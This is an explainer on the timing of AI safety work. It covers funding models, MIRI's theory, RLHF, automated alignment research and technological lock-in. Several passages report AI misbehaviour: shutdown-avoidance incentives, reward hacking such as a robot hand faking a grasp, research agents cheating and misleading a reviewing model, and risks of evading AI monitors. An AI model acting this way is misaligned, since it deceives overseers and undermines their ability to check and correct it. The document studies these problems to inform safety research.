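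The probability ratio came from only eight people, who answered after a discussion, and each of the other medians came from only five answers. Estimates of the ratio of total effort ranged from 1.4 to 30. Multiplying together the lowest answers for each ratio in the first model gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the result. He concluded only that neither case was worth several orders of magnitude more than the other, and that people should take early arrival more seriously than they would based on its probability alone.

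### Saving money or spending it

Funders face a version of the same choice, since they can pay for safety work now or save the money for later. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer, 2022) models this choice for a hypothetical funder who controls all the AI safety money held by effective altruists, members of a movement that looks for the most useful ways to give and work. Each year the funder can buy research, buy influence over how companies develop AGI, or save. In the model, research and influence together determine how prepared people are when AGI arrives.

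The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve:

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

Here S is preparedness, S₀ is the level that gives a 50% chance of success, and l sets how steep the curve is. Extra preparation helps a lot in the middle of the curve and little near either end. For each year, the program multiplies the chance of success by the probability that AGI arrives that year, then discounts the result by 2% a year to allow for other disasters that might make the work useless. It searches for the spending plan with the highest total across all years.

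The table shows roughly what share of its money the funder should spend each year, on average, between 2022 and 2030. At the time, effective altruists were spending at most about 3% a year on AI safety.

| Median arrival of AGI | Safety is easy | Safety is of medium difficulty | Safety is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–6.5% |

AGI's arrival date matters most when safety is hard. If AGI is also close, a funder has little reason to save, because hardly any time is left to spend the money. If AGI is far away, a funder near the bottom of the curve may do better to save until it can afford to reach the steep part. Compared with spending 4% every year, the best plan raised the score by 39% when safety was of medium difficulty and AGI was due around 2030, but by less than 2% when safety was hard and AGI was due around 2050.

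Cook and Corlouer also tried adding the fire alarm that Yudkowsky said would never come. In their version, the funder learns from the alarm exactly when AGI will arrive. The score was 36% higher than with no alarm if the funder spent 10% of its money during a six-month alarm, and 56% higher if it spent 20% during a year-long one.

The best plan spent more beforehand when there was going to be an alarm, even though an alarm might seem a good reason to save. A likely reason is that Cook, who chose the inputs, expected rushed research to go badly. He assumed that doubling the money for research during the alarm would produce only about 3.5% more research, while doubling the stock of earlier research would make the last-minute work about 23% more productive. On those assumptions, an alarm mainly benefits people who have already done a lot of work.

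The model has around 40 inputs, and Cook admitted to thinking about some of them for only five minutes. He guessed that research loses 3% of its value a year, which means it would lose half in about 23 years, but that influence over developers loses half its value in less than three. Ord had counted political influence among the resources worth building early, because people can use it for whatever turns out to matter. If Cook's guess was right, influence gained in 2014 would have kept only 5% of its value by 2026 without further effort. When Cook later let nearly all the inputs vary, the best fixed rate of spending was 4 to 6% a year, far less than the 35% in the most urgent case.

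The model's acknowledged main weakness is that it doesn't properly account for research that other people pay for. If outsiders do a lot of research, the timing of the funder's own spending hardly matters. The model also assumes that spending can't delay AGI.

The funding assumptions failed almost at once. Cook and Corlouer put effective altruists' total wealth at $32.3 billion, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. They published on 24 October 2022, and FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks later. They had also estimated that the movement's money was growing by about 20% a year, but the same calculation without Bankman-Fried's fortune gives about 7%.

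This weakened the figures more than the conclusion. When Cook and Corlouer tried a growth rate of 5%, the best plan was to spend more slowly, but still faster than effective altruists were spending at the time. The collapse also showed a risk of saving that their main model left out. A funder that had kept its money in Bankman-Fried's companies to spend in a later decade would have had little left.

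### Hanson's case for waiting

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that early work on controlling AI is worth much. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, he expects AI to develop like energy or transport. He thinks many competing suppliers will sell systems of similar ability, the systems will improve gradually, and people will mostly deal with problems as they appear. If a taxi firm's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI that ran a company and ignored its investors would be more serious, but Hanson compares this to a coup by human managers, which existing institutions can usually handle. Where bystanders might get hurt, he would rely on liability insurance.

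He then argues that people have usually learned to control a technology by studying how it does concrete tasks, which they can't do long before it exists. He also argues that money invested now will pay for far more analysis later. He would see more reason to start early if one team's AI could suddenly overtake every other system, as Yudkowsky expects. But he thinks this is unlikely, because technologies as broad as AI have seldom advanced in such large jumps. He is puzzled by people who agree with him on this and still treat AI safety as urgent.

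Cook and Corlouer assumed that doubling a year's research budget produces only 23% more research. On that assumption, a funder who skips one year and spends double the next gets about 1.2 years' worth of research instead of 2. Hanson's argument about investment is stronger if the whole programme is delayed. Over 20 years at 5% interest, money grows to 2.65 times its original value, which would produce about a third more research each year. He is right that waiting is better if there are 20 years to spare and enough time afterwards to finish the work. If AI may arrive sooner, the extra research could come too late.

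Hanson's argument about detail runs into a similar difficulty. Ord (2026) argued in *Broad Timelines* that uncertainty about dates probably won't clear up until transformative AI has almost arrived, when only hurried and blunt responses will be left. The danger doesn't require one sudden breakthrough. In an interview that Robert Wiblin (2026) summarised in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord considered what would happen if AI helped researchers make five years of progress in one. People might then miss the smaller failures that would normally prompt them to improve safety. Hanson's plan to deal with problems as they appear depends on those failures.

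When Hanson wrote his essay, he thought no machine-learning system seemed "remotely inclined to mount a coup". The break-ins of July 2026 make that harder to say now, though they were not coups. Insurance could cover such damage as long as it stayed small enough for an insurer to pay. The break-ins also gave researchers some of the concrete detail that Hanson wanted to wait for, so by his own reasoning the case for waiting is weaker now than when he made it.

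### Ord's 25 to 35 years

In 2014 Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away, based on a survey of 174 experts. Their median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, though the most prominent researchers in the group said 2050. Twelve years later, in *Broad Timelines*, he gave his own median as 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that was doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. The expected date had hardly changed, so much less time was left.

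The larger change was in how he treated the uncertainty. In 2014 he based his advice on the median dates. In 2026 he stressed his 80% confidence interval, 3 to 100 years, and gave a 20% chance of arrival within five years. He had wanted people to spend the decade to 2024 mainly on building the field. If specific research became the priority after that, researchers would have 14 years before 2038 but only 7 before 2031.

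Cotton-Barratt's figure for the probability of early arrival is probably more out of date. His early period runs until 2035, and with a median arrival date of 2038, arrival in that period can no longer be only 0.22 times as likely as arrival in the later one. If the two were equally likely and his other ratios stayed the same, the first model would give 15 and the second 3, so both would favour work aimed at early arrival. But the other ratios will have changed too, and nobody has published a new set of estimates in the same form.

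The advice to build the field has some support. Ord recalled meeting Allan Dafoe about ten years earlier, when Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance and Ord didn't understand what he meant. Hundreds of people now work in that field. Ord chose this example because it succeeded, so it can't show how often such projects succeed.

Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts the effective altruism community's past growth at 10 to 25% a year. At that rate, the community's resources would grow 3- to 15-fold over 12 years. This is well below the hundredfold return Ord had hoped for from an hour of early recruiting, although one well-chosen recruiter might do much better than average.

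### Whether early arrival offers more leverage

People now planning AI safety work disagree about leverage, meaning how much a given effort would achieve if AI arrived at a particular time, regardless of how likely that time is. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* argued that most people should aim at early arrival because leverage is higher there. In the commenter's view, fewer people are preparing for it, the risk is greater, and it is easier to see what would help because the world will have changed less. The commenter also thought that work aimed at early arrival would usually remain useful if AI came late, but that work aimed at late arrival would help less if AI came early. The commenter gave a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five.

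Forethought agreed with only part of this. Its note compared worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It estimated that if people avoided an AI takeover, the future would be worth 30 to 50% more on average in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, mainly because a fast, early transition would make it easier for a few people to seize power. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

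The note's conclusion depended on what people could contribute. Experienced researchers who could start straight away might well reach that threshold, so they should lean towards the earlier date. Funders should lean towards the later one, because they would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well in so little time, and with longer they might be able to hire large numbers of AI workers. For other efforts to improve the future, such as preventing coups, the note favoured cases more than ten years away.

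Forethought called the note rough and produced its estimates by multiplying guesses about power, war and human values. It gave the 2045 case the lowest value, mainly because it expected authoritarian governments such as China's to have more influence by then. A reader objected that the note barely explained why the United States would lose its lead.

The note deliberately left out probabilities, but Cotton-Barratt's reasoning shows how to include them. Suppose arrival in 2035 is three times as likely as in 2027. For preparing for 2027 to be the better choice, someone must then be able to reduce the risk by about 4 to 4.5 times as much as they could for 2035. With logarithmic returns, they could if total work on the problem grew by more than that factor between the two dates, which requires growth of about 20% a year. Forethought's range of 10 to 25% includes that rate, so either date could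 be the better one to prepare for.

Funders and researchers might choose differently under the same calculation. If a funder's savings grow as fast as the total amount of work, that growth offsets the falling value of each extra unit of work, and the funder has no special reason to spend early. Researchers can't save this year's working time and have more of it later in the same way.

AI itself may also do much of the work. *Which questions can't we punt?*, a post about AI strategy research, argues that AI will eventually give people far more capacity for this research. Work done today could then be worth orders of magnitude less, unless it helps before that point. The post therefore recommends focusing on decisions that can't wait until then. This is a new version of one of Ord's reasons for working late, that somebody else would have done the work anyway.

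Ord replied that the effect was real but weaker than the post suggested, because nobody could be sure which questions AI would answer in time. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI does more than a hundred times as much work on a question before people need the answer, and a 50% chance that it does almost none. Present work on the question then keeps about half its value, or about a tenth if the chance that AI does the work is 90%.

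Ord found it hard to be more than 90% confident, because outsiders might not have access to the best systems, people might need the answer sooner than expected, or AI might get good at engineering long before it got good at philosophy. Again assuming logarithmic returns, he calculated that a question with a 50% chance of becoming redundant should get half as much total work as an equally important question with no such chance, and one with a 90% chance should get a tenth as much.

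In 2014 Ord thought that specific research done early might be worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later. By 2026 he was defending projects that take years to produce results against people who thought AI was too close for such projects. He estimated that a book takes about five years to have an effect, so on his own forecast it would keep 80% of its expected value. In the interview with Wiblin, he accepted that a five-year project might lose as much as half its value because AI arrived first, but said this would hardly matter if the project would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact of the alternative.

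Toby Ord agreed that work to prepare for AGI arriving early had special advantages, and thought governments were still doing too little of it. He recommended that different people prepare for different dates, so that somebody covered each plausible one. He almost didn't write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close. After it came out, he thought there was no time for another book. He now believes he gave that argument too much weight.

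## Whether safety research can be done before the systems exist

Ord, Cotton-Barratt and Hanson asked how much early technical research is worth. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, doubted that anyone could do it. In 2023 he said that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, because nobody had invented either machine yet. According to 21st Century Chronicle, he added that turbojets eventually became "incredibly reliable and safe" and that AI would too.

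LeCun made the argument more fully in May 2024, in a post on X that Business Process Incubator's *Yann LeCun* reprints. Jan Leike, who had just resigned as a head of safety research at OpenAI, had written that people urgently needed to work out how to control AI much smarter than themselves. LeCun replied that people first needed at least "a hint of a design" for something cleverer than a house cat. He compared Leike's call to someone in 1925 urging immediate work on controlling aircraft that could carry hundreds of passengers across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. Long-haul jets did become safe, he wrote, but through decades of careful engineering, not through "some sort of magical recipe for safety".

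The strongest form of the argument for waiting doesn't depend on when advanced AI will arrive. Engineers can't test a safety measure on a machine that doesn't exist, and they can't know which parts of the machine will fail. Ord calls this difficulty in foreseeing future problems "nearsightedness" and thinks it makes early research less valuable. If LeCun is right, early research is nearly worthless.

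The history of aircraft gives him only partial support. The people who built jets inherited much of their safety knowledge from older machines. In the 1850s and 1860s, for example, the German engineer August Wöhler studied how repeated loads crack railway axles. That knowledge wasn't enough to prevent accidents. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air within three months. Investigators traced the cause to metal fatigue by repeatedly pressurising a cabin in a water tank until it split. Engineers made jets safe partly by studying crashes, which works only if people survive the failures and can correct them.

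AI safety research was under way before large language models came into wide use. Some researchers worked on the theory of machines smarter than people, while others tried out safety methods on the simple learning systems available at the time.

### The theory of machines nobody had built

The best-known theoretical programme came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. According to a strategy update by MIRI (2024), the institute first aimed to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because Yudkowsky assumed that greater intelligence would bring better morals. He changed his mind, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend. In December 2014 it published *Our new technical research agenda overview*, with six supporting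 papers.

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) conceded much of the point that LeCun made to Leike ten years later. They wrote that without working designs for smarter-than-human systems, it was "difficult if not impossible" to begin most of the work. To find the part that people could begin, they looked for problems that almost any very capable system would raise, that few others were studying, that mattered for safety in particular, and that people couldn't safely leave to AI.

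Soares and Fallenstein explained their aim with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because a chess position doesn't determine the next move the way one step in a calculation determines the next. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly by searching the tree of possible moves and replies. The full tree is far too large for any computer to search, but programmers need the idea of it to judge whether a shortcut is any good. Soares and Fallenstein hoped to provide similar foundations for safe AI.

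One problem they studied was how to design a machine that lets people correct it, a property they called corrigibility. A machine with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't reach the goal afterwards. If its designers reward it for being off, it has a reason to get itself switched off. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a set of preferences that would make the machine shut down when someone pressed a button, but give it no reason to cause or prevent the press. They thought the best proposal at the time solved only part of the problem.

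MIRI's most substantial result concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) promised "a major breakthrough" on it, and Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published *Logical Induction* that September. They imagined a market in which a share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true, so its price acts as a probability. They proved that an algorithm can set the prices so that no trader with a fast enough strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, but like Shannon's tree, it was meant to show what a good answer looks like.

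Developers have found little use for logical induction or MIRI's work on decision theory in training. They train a language model by adjusting billions of numerical weights until it predicts text well, and then train it further on examples, human preferences and automatic scores. None of these usual steps involves either line of work. MIRI's descriptions of the problems have remained more useful. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), an agenda for training AI on human judgements, lists several MIRI papers among the earlier work it builds on.

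Some people had expected this result. In 2016 the funder Open Philanthropy had reviewers examine five of MIRI's best recent papers and results. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support* (2016) records a consensus that such work was unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Despite "strong reservations" about MIRI's research, the funder gave it $500,000, partly because MIRI had been early to describe the alignment problem.

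MIRI also tried to work on the kind of AI that companies were building. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) set out eight problems for machine learning, and MIRI planned to spend about half its time on them. One was to make a system detect when its training examples leave a question open. The paper illustrated this with an old story about a neural network that seemed to tell Soviet tanks from American ones but had actually learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones.

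In 2017 MIRI moved its main effort to a different programme that involved much more engineering. Three years later Nate Soares wrote that this programme had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. In December 2024 MIRI (2024) said that research across the whole field, including its own, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

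MIRI and LeCun draw opposite conclusions from this slow progress. LeCun thinks safety research can't be done until the machines exist. MIRI thinks the research has to come first, and now campaigns for governments to suspend the development of the most capable AI. In effect, it believes the research will take longer than the time left before those systems arrive.

MIRI's pessimism about theory may be premature. A commenter on its strategy update estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to the central problem, many of them starting from similar assumptions. The commenter also noted that physicists spent decades looking for the ether, the supposed carrier of light waves, before Einstein showed they didn't need it. A field that looks stuck can move quickly once someone drops a mistaken idea, though nobody can plan for that.

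### From backflips to chatbots

In June 2016, a month before MIRI published its eight problems, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary cleaning robot:

- It might knock over a vase because going around it takes longer.
- It might cover up a mess instead of cleaning it, if its reward depends on seeing no mess.
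- Its owner might have time to check only a small part of its work.
- It might stick a wet mop into an electrical socket while trying out new methods.
- It might apply habits from a factory floor to an office, where they are dangerous.

Taylor and colleagues saw a fair amount of overlap between their own list of problems and the one by Amodei and his co-authors. The main difference was that Amodei's group chose problems that researchers could study by experiment in existing systems.

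Amodei and Paul Christiano, another of the six, soon worked on the third problem with researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Leike, whom LeCun would answer seven years later. They published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* in June 2017. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward. Somebody has to write the rule that gives the reward. This is hard for a task such as a backflip, which people can recognise but not easily define.

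Christiano and his colleagues showed people pairs of short video clips of the program's behaviour and asked which was better. A second neural network learned to predict the answers by giving each clip a score, R. It calculated the chance that a person would prefer clip A to clip B as:

P(A over B) = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

If two clips have equal scores, the chance that a person prefers clip A is 50%. If A's score is higher by 1, the chance is 73%. The first program then trained to earn high scores, while people compared more clips to keep the scores accurate. This method became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

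People had to judge less than 1% of what the program did. They taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. On a set of standard simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as the true reward. Atari games needed about 5,500, and the results were more mixed. OpenAI also reported a failure in which a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object.

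Christiano and his colleagues posted their paper on 12 June 2017, the same day researchers at Google posted "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. RLHF's inventors therefore developed it before they could have known what people would mainly use it for.

OpenAI began applying the method to language models in 2019. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) used it on GPT-3, which could continue a text fluently but often ignored what the user wanted. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's outputs. The smallest version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, had 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable weights), but people preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

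OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way later that year, and RLHF or a closely related method became standard practice. For Llama 2-Chat, released in 2023, Touvron and colleagues at Meta used over 1.4 million human comparisons, more than a thousand times as many as the backflip needed.

RLHF also made language models easier to sell. If people prefer a small model's answers to those of a model over a hundred times its size, the developer has a better product as well as a more obedient model. Some safety researchers therefore blame RLHF for helping to bring about ChatGPT and the race that followed. Christiano replied in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that simpler methods already worked nearly as well and that others would have had increasing reason to develop RLHF anyway. He also thought holding it back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, making later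 progress more sudden.

If Christiano is right that others would have developed RLHF anyway, he deserves less of the critics' blame, but early safety work also deserves less credit, because it only produced the method sooner. If RLHF shortened the remaining safety work by a year but also brought advanced AI a year closer, people gained no time.

### Why one line of work carried over

Researchers could move RLHF from robots to text partly because it needs only outputs that people can compare, so they didn't have to know how either network worked inside. They could also see within hours whether a change helped, and once RLHF improved products, companies had a reason to fund its development. MIRI's theory had none of these advantages. It described idealised reasoners, and researchers could not use any existing machine to test whether the descriptions were useful.

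Findings from experiments on existing systems don't necessarily carry over to later ones. In 2013 researchers found that tiny changes to a picture could make a neural network misidentify it, and many others spent the next decade looking for defences. The same problem appeared in language models, where users write "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, but the earlier work supplied no dependable defence. The list of problems also had to be revised, partly because large models had raised new difficulties. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), which shares two authors with *Concrete Problems*, set out a new list five years after that paper.

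MIRI's agenda and RLHF are only two examples, and people discuss RLHF today because it worked. They also differed in so many ways that we can't tell which difference mattered. MIRI's agenda was theoretical and came from a small non-profit, while RLHF was experimental and had the support of two of the richest AI laboratories. More importantly, neither has yet faced the test that MIRI had in mind. RLHF depends on people being able to tell good outputs from bad ones, and it could fail once AI does work that they can't judge. Some of the neglected theory might then prove useful.

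*Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a forum post about LeCun's views, reports that he considers current language models uncontrollable but too weak to be a threat. If human-level AI will come from a different design, the success of RLHF on language models is little evidence that today's safety methods will work on it. But RLHF has already carried over once between very different systems, from simulated robots to chatbots, so a change of design wouldn't necessarily make it useless.

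A reader who commented on *MIRI's technical research agenda* when it came out suggested a position between MIRI's and LeCun's. The reader doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced AI existed, and thought safety and capability had to develop together. In the reader's experience, even a primitive prototype was immensely valuable for thinking about safety. The history of RLHF fits this view better than LeCun's, because simulated robots and Atari games were enough of a prototype to start with.

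### Leaving the research to AI

The newest argument for starting safety research late is that AI systems will soon do the research themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude looked for ways to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. Anthropic said that its agents outperformed human researchers. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a broader test, in which AI agents worked on ten common faults in language models.

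For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. Another copy of Opus 4.8 checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying the behaviour of a stronger model. The agent then trained a small open model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored it. The agents could see one another's results before trying again.

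A method's score on each test was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. Each fault had three to five tests, and Chen and colleagues combined the scores using a geometric mean so that an agent couldn't make up for failing one test by doing very well on another. Closing 80% of the gap on one test and 20% on a second, for example, would give a combined score of 40%, rather than the 50% an ordinary average would give. A method that made no progress on one of the tests scored zero overall.

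| Fault | What the model does | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it has internally marked as false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows an instruction hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
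| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert action for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

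The leading methods also beat the untrained model on tests the agents had never seen, and selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by as much as 12 points, and the check for lost abilities was too coarse to rule out drops of that size.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers to spend up to eight hours each developing ideas. All had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the faults. They produced 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

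This comparison put the people at a disadvantage because they couldn't test and improve their ideas, whereas the agents tried about 150 methods for each fault and kept the best, which might have won partly by luck. The most striking figures also mix two kinds of average. On deception, Anthropic reported that the agents closed 85% of the gap and people only 20%, but the first figure averages the best methods from several runs, while the second averages all six human proposals. Anthropic put the agents' lead over the best human proposal at only 20%. Chen and colleagues don't treat the contest as a direct comparison, and suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods and people then refine them.

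The argument for late work requires a weaker AI to make a stronger one safe, and they also tried something closer to that. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. Training on that data closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Both figures cover only the ten faults and come from simulated conversations that an AI judged.

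The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance, though eight tried to mislead the reviewer about what they were doing. None of the cheating produced a method that Chen and colleagues reported as a success. But they relied on Opus 4.8 to detect the cheating, and they warned that an AI trying harder to hide it might succeed.

Their study covers problems for which people had already built good tests. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), at the UK's AI Security Institute, consider problems without such tests in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They argue that AI systems doing safety research could produce a convincing but badly mistaken case that a new model is safe, even if none of them is trying to deceive anyone. Somebody has to judge what a test on a weak model implies for a strong one, and people often judge this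 kind of question wrongly. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but people might discover that an AI is dangerous only after they had released it.

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to catch than those of human researchers. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice, as the robot hand in front of the camera showed on a small scale. AI may also make errors that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to a model that it is being tested.

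Combining evidence from several safety tests is also difficult because the tests may share a flaw. Suppose a developer runs five tests, each with a 10% chance of passing a dangerous model. The chance that all five pass it is 1 in 100,000 if the tests fail independently, but could be as high as 1 in 10 if they share a flaw. Copies of the same AI are likely to share flaws, and in Chen and colleagues' main experiment, Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, approved the code and looked for cheating. Tests that people had chosen and a separate scoring program provided some protection.

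Soares and Fallenstein saw part of this difficulty in 2014. They expected AI to take over much of computer science, so they chose problems they thought people couldn't safely hand over. They warned against delegating a crucial task before understanding exactly what it was. This part of their agenda has held up better than the mathematics. People can leave the search for better training methods to AI only after they have built tests they trust. For work they can't conclusively test, they need a way to train AI to do it reliably or to check the results. Bowkis and colleagues report minimal progress on that so far.

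## Why early choices become hard to change

Even if most safety research has to wait for real systems, people keep making choices in the meantime. Developers settle on ways to build and train models, other companies build products around those models, and governments pass laws or decide not to. Some of these choices become too hard to change, which economists call lock-in. Starting early could therefore matter even for questions nobody can answer yet, because an answer is little use if it comes too late to act on.

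### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the problem its best-known form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about them and can still change the technology. He thought these conditions seldom held at the same time. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) quotes his summary that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, change is slow and expensive.

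Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 people could easily have changed the design of cars and the rules for using them, but they couldn't foresee the air pollution. Decades later people could see the damage, but too much else depended on cars for them to be changed easily. Collingridge called this entrenchment. Other technologies adjust to a successful one, so people can't change it without also changing the others.

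The example overstates how little people knew early on. They had some of the knowledge they needed while change was still easy, but they didn't agree on it. Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923, and by 1925 the physician Alice Hamilton and others were warning officials that it would poison people. Their opponents disputed the danger. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling describe how one leading authority on lead came to dominate the research in the 1930s, and how his findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. The last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped in 2021.

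Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He advised people to make decisions that were easy to correct, or "corrigible", a word MIRI later applied to machines. A decision is corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage, and they can soon undo it. Collingridge therefore favoured keeping several technical options open and choosing those with low fixed costs. He distrusted projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power stations and the space shuttle. By these standards, a company's rule about how it trains its next model is far easier to correct than a data centre it has already built.

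Croy found a gap in this advice. Flexibility costs money, and nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be, which Collingridge had said people can't know early on. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution, let alone judged whether it was worth paying. Croy also pointed out that a less flexible course may be reasonable when time is short, as in the search for an AIDS cure or a race to be first in a market.

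Croy answered that people are seldom completely ignorant of a technology's effects. In 1990, for example, they could forecast the effects of an electric car much better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of the car. He suggested making sure that some of the options under development, not necessarily all, are easy to correct. AI fits this account better than it fits Collingridge's. In 2016, researchers could already describe how an AI might cheat on its reward, using the example of an imaginary cleaning robot, but they couldn't say which products would have the problem or how much harm it would do.

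Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, propose getting some of the missing knowledge through experiments that put volunteers in a simulated future and measure how they behave. From 2016 the three researchers asked people how driverless cars should choose between victims in unavoidable crashes, and one of their studies collected over 40 million decisions. They admit that people may be poor at predicting their own reactions to something unfamiliar. The method is also better suited to studying how the public will respond to a machine than to finding out what the machine will do.

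### A model of lock-in

Collingridge described entrenchment mainly through cases. In the 1980s the economist W. Brian Arthur used models in which early success makes later success more likely to study how entrenchment can arise from small accidents. A simple version starts with an urn holding one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The colours could stand for two designs, and each new ball for a customer who copies an earlier one.

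If the first draw is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, and the chance of drawing red again rises from 1/2 to 2/3. After many draws the share of red balls settles down, but nobody can predict where. Hand explains in *History Matters* that every final share is equally likely, so it is as likely to fall between 0 and 10% as between 45 and 55%.

The average outcome is easier to predict. Suppose r of the n balls are red. The next draw is red with probability r/n, so the expected number of red balls after it is r + r/n. The urn then holds n + 1 balls, which makes the expected share of red

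(r + r/n) / (n + 1) = r/n

Suppose an urn holds one red ball and one ball of another colour, and each ball drawn is put back with an extra ball of the same colour. Red's expected share after each draw equals its share before the draw, so its expected final share equals its present share. Adding a red ball before the drawing starts therefore raises red's expected final share from 1/2 to 2/3. Once the urn holds 50 balls of each colour, adding one red ball raises it only to 51/101, and reaching 2/3 would take 50 extra red balls.

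| Balls in the urn | Expected final share of red | Chance that red ends with more than half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 red, 1 blue | 50% | 50% |
| 2 red, 1 blue | 67% | 75% |
| 50 red, 50 blue | 50% | 50% |
| 51 red, 50 blue | 50.5% | 54% |

In this urn, early choices matter more than late ones, but both colours usually keep a fair share, so it doesn't show one design driving out the other. That happens only if the leader's advantage grows faster than its share. Hand's second version uses an S-shaped curve for the chance of drawing each colour. When red has 2/3 of the balls, the next ball has about an 84% chance of being red, rather than 67%, and the urn soon fills almost entirely with one colour.

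Hand also used an urn with three colours to model the competition between types of nuclear reactor. Light-water reactors had a head start because the US Navy had studied them for submarines, so Hand gave them four balls and the two rival designs one each. Light water ended with the largest share in nine of ten simulations, though its share ranged from 28% to 81% across all ten. Its actual share reached about 70%. The match is weak evidence, because Hand chose the size of the head start arbitrarily.

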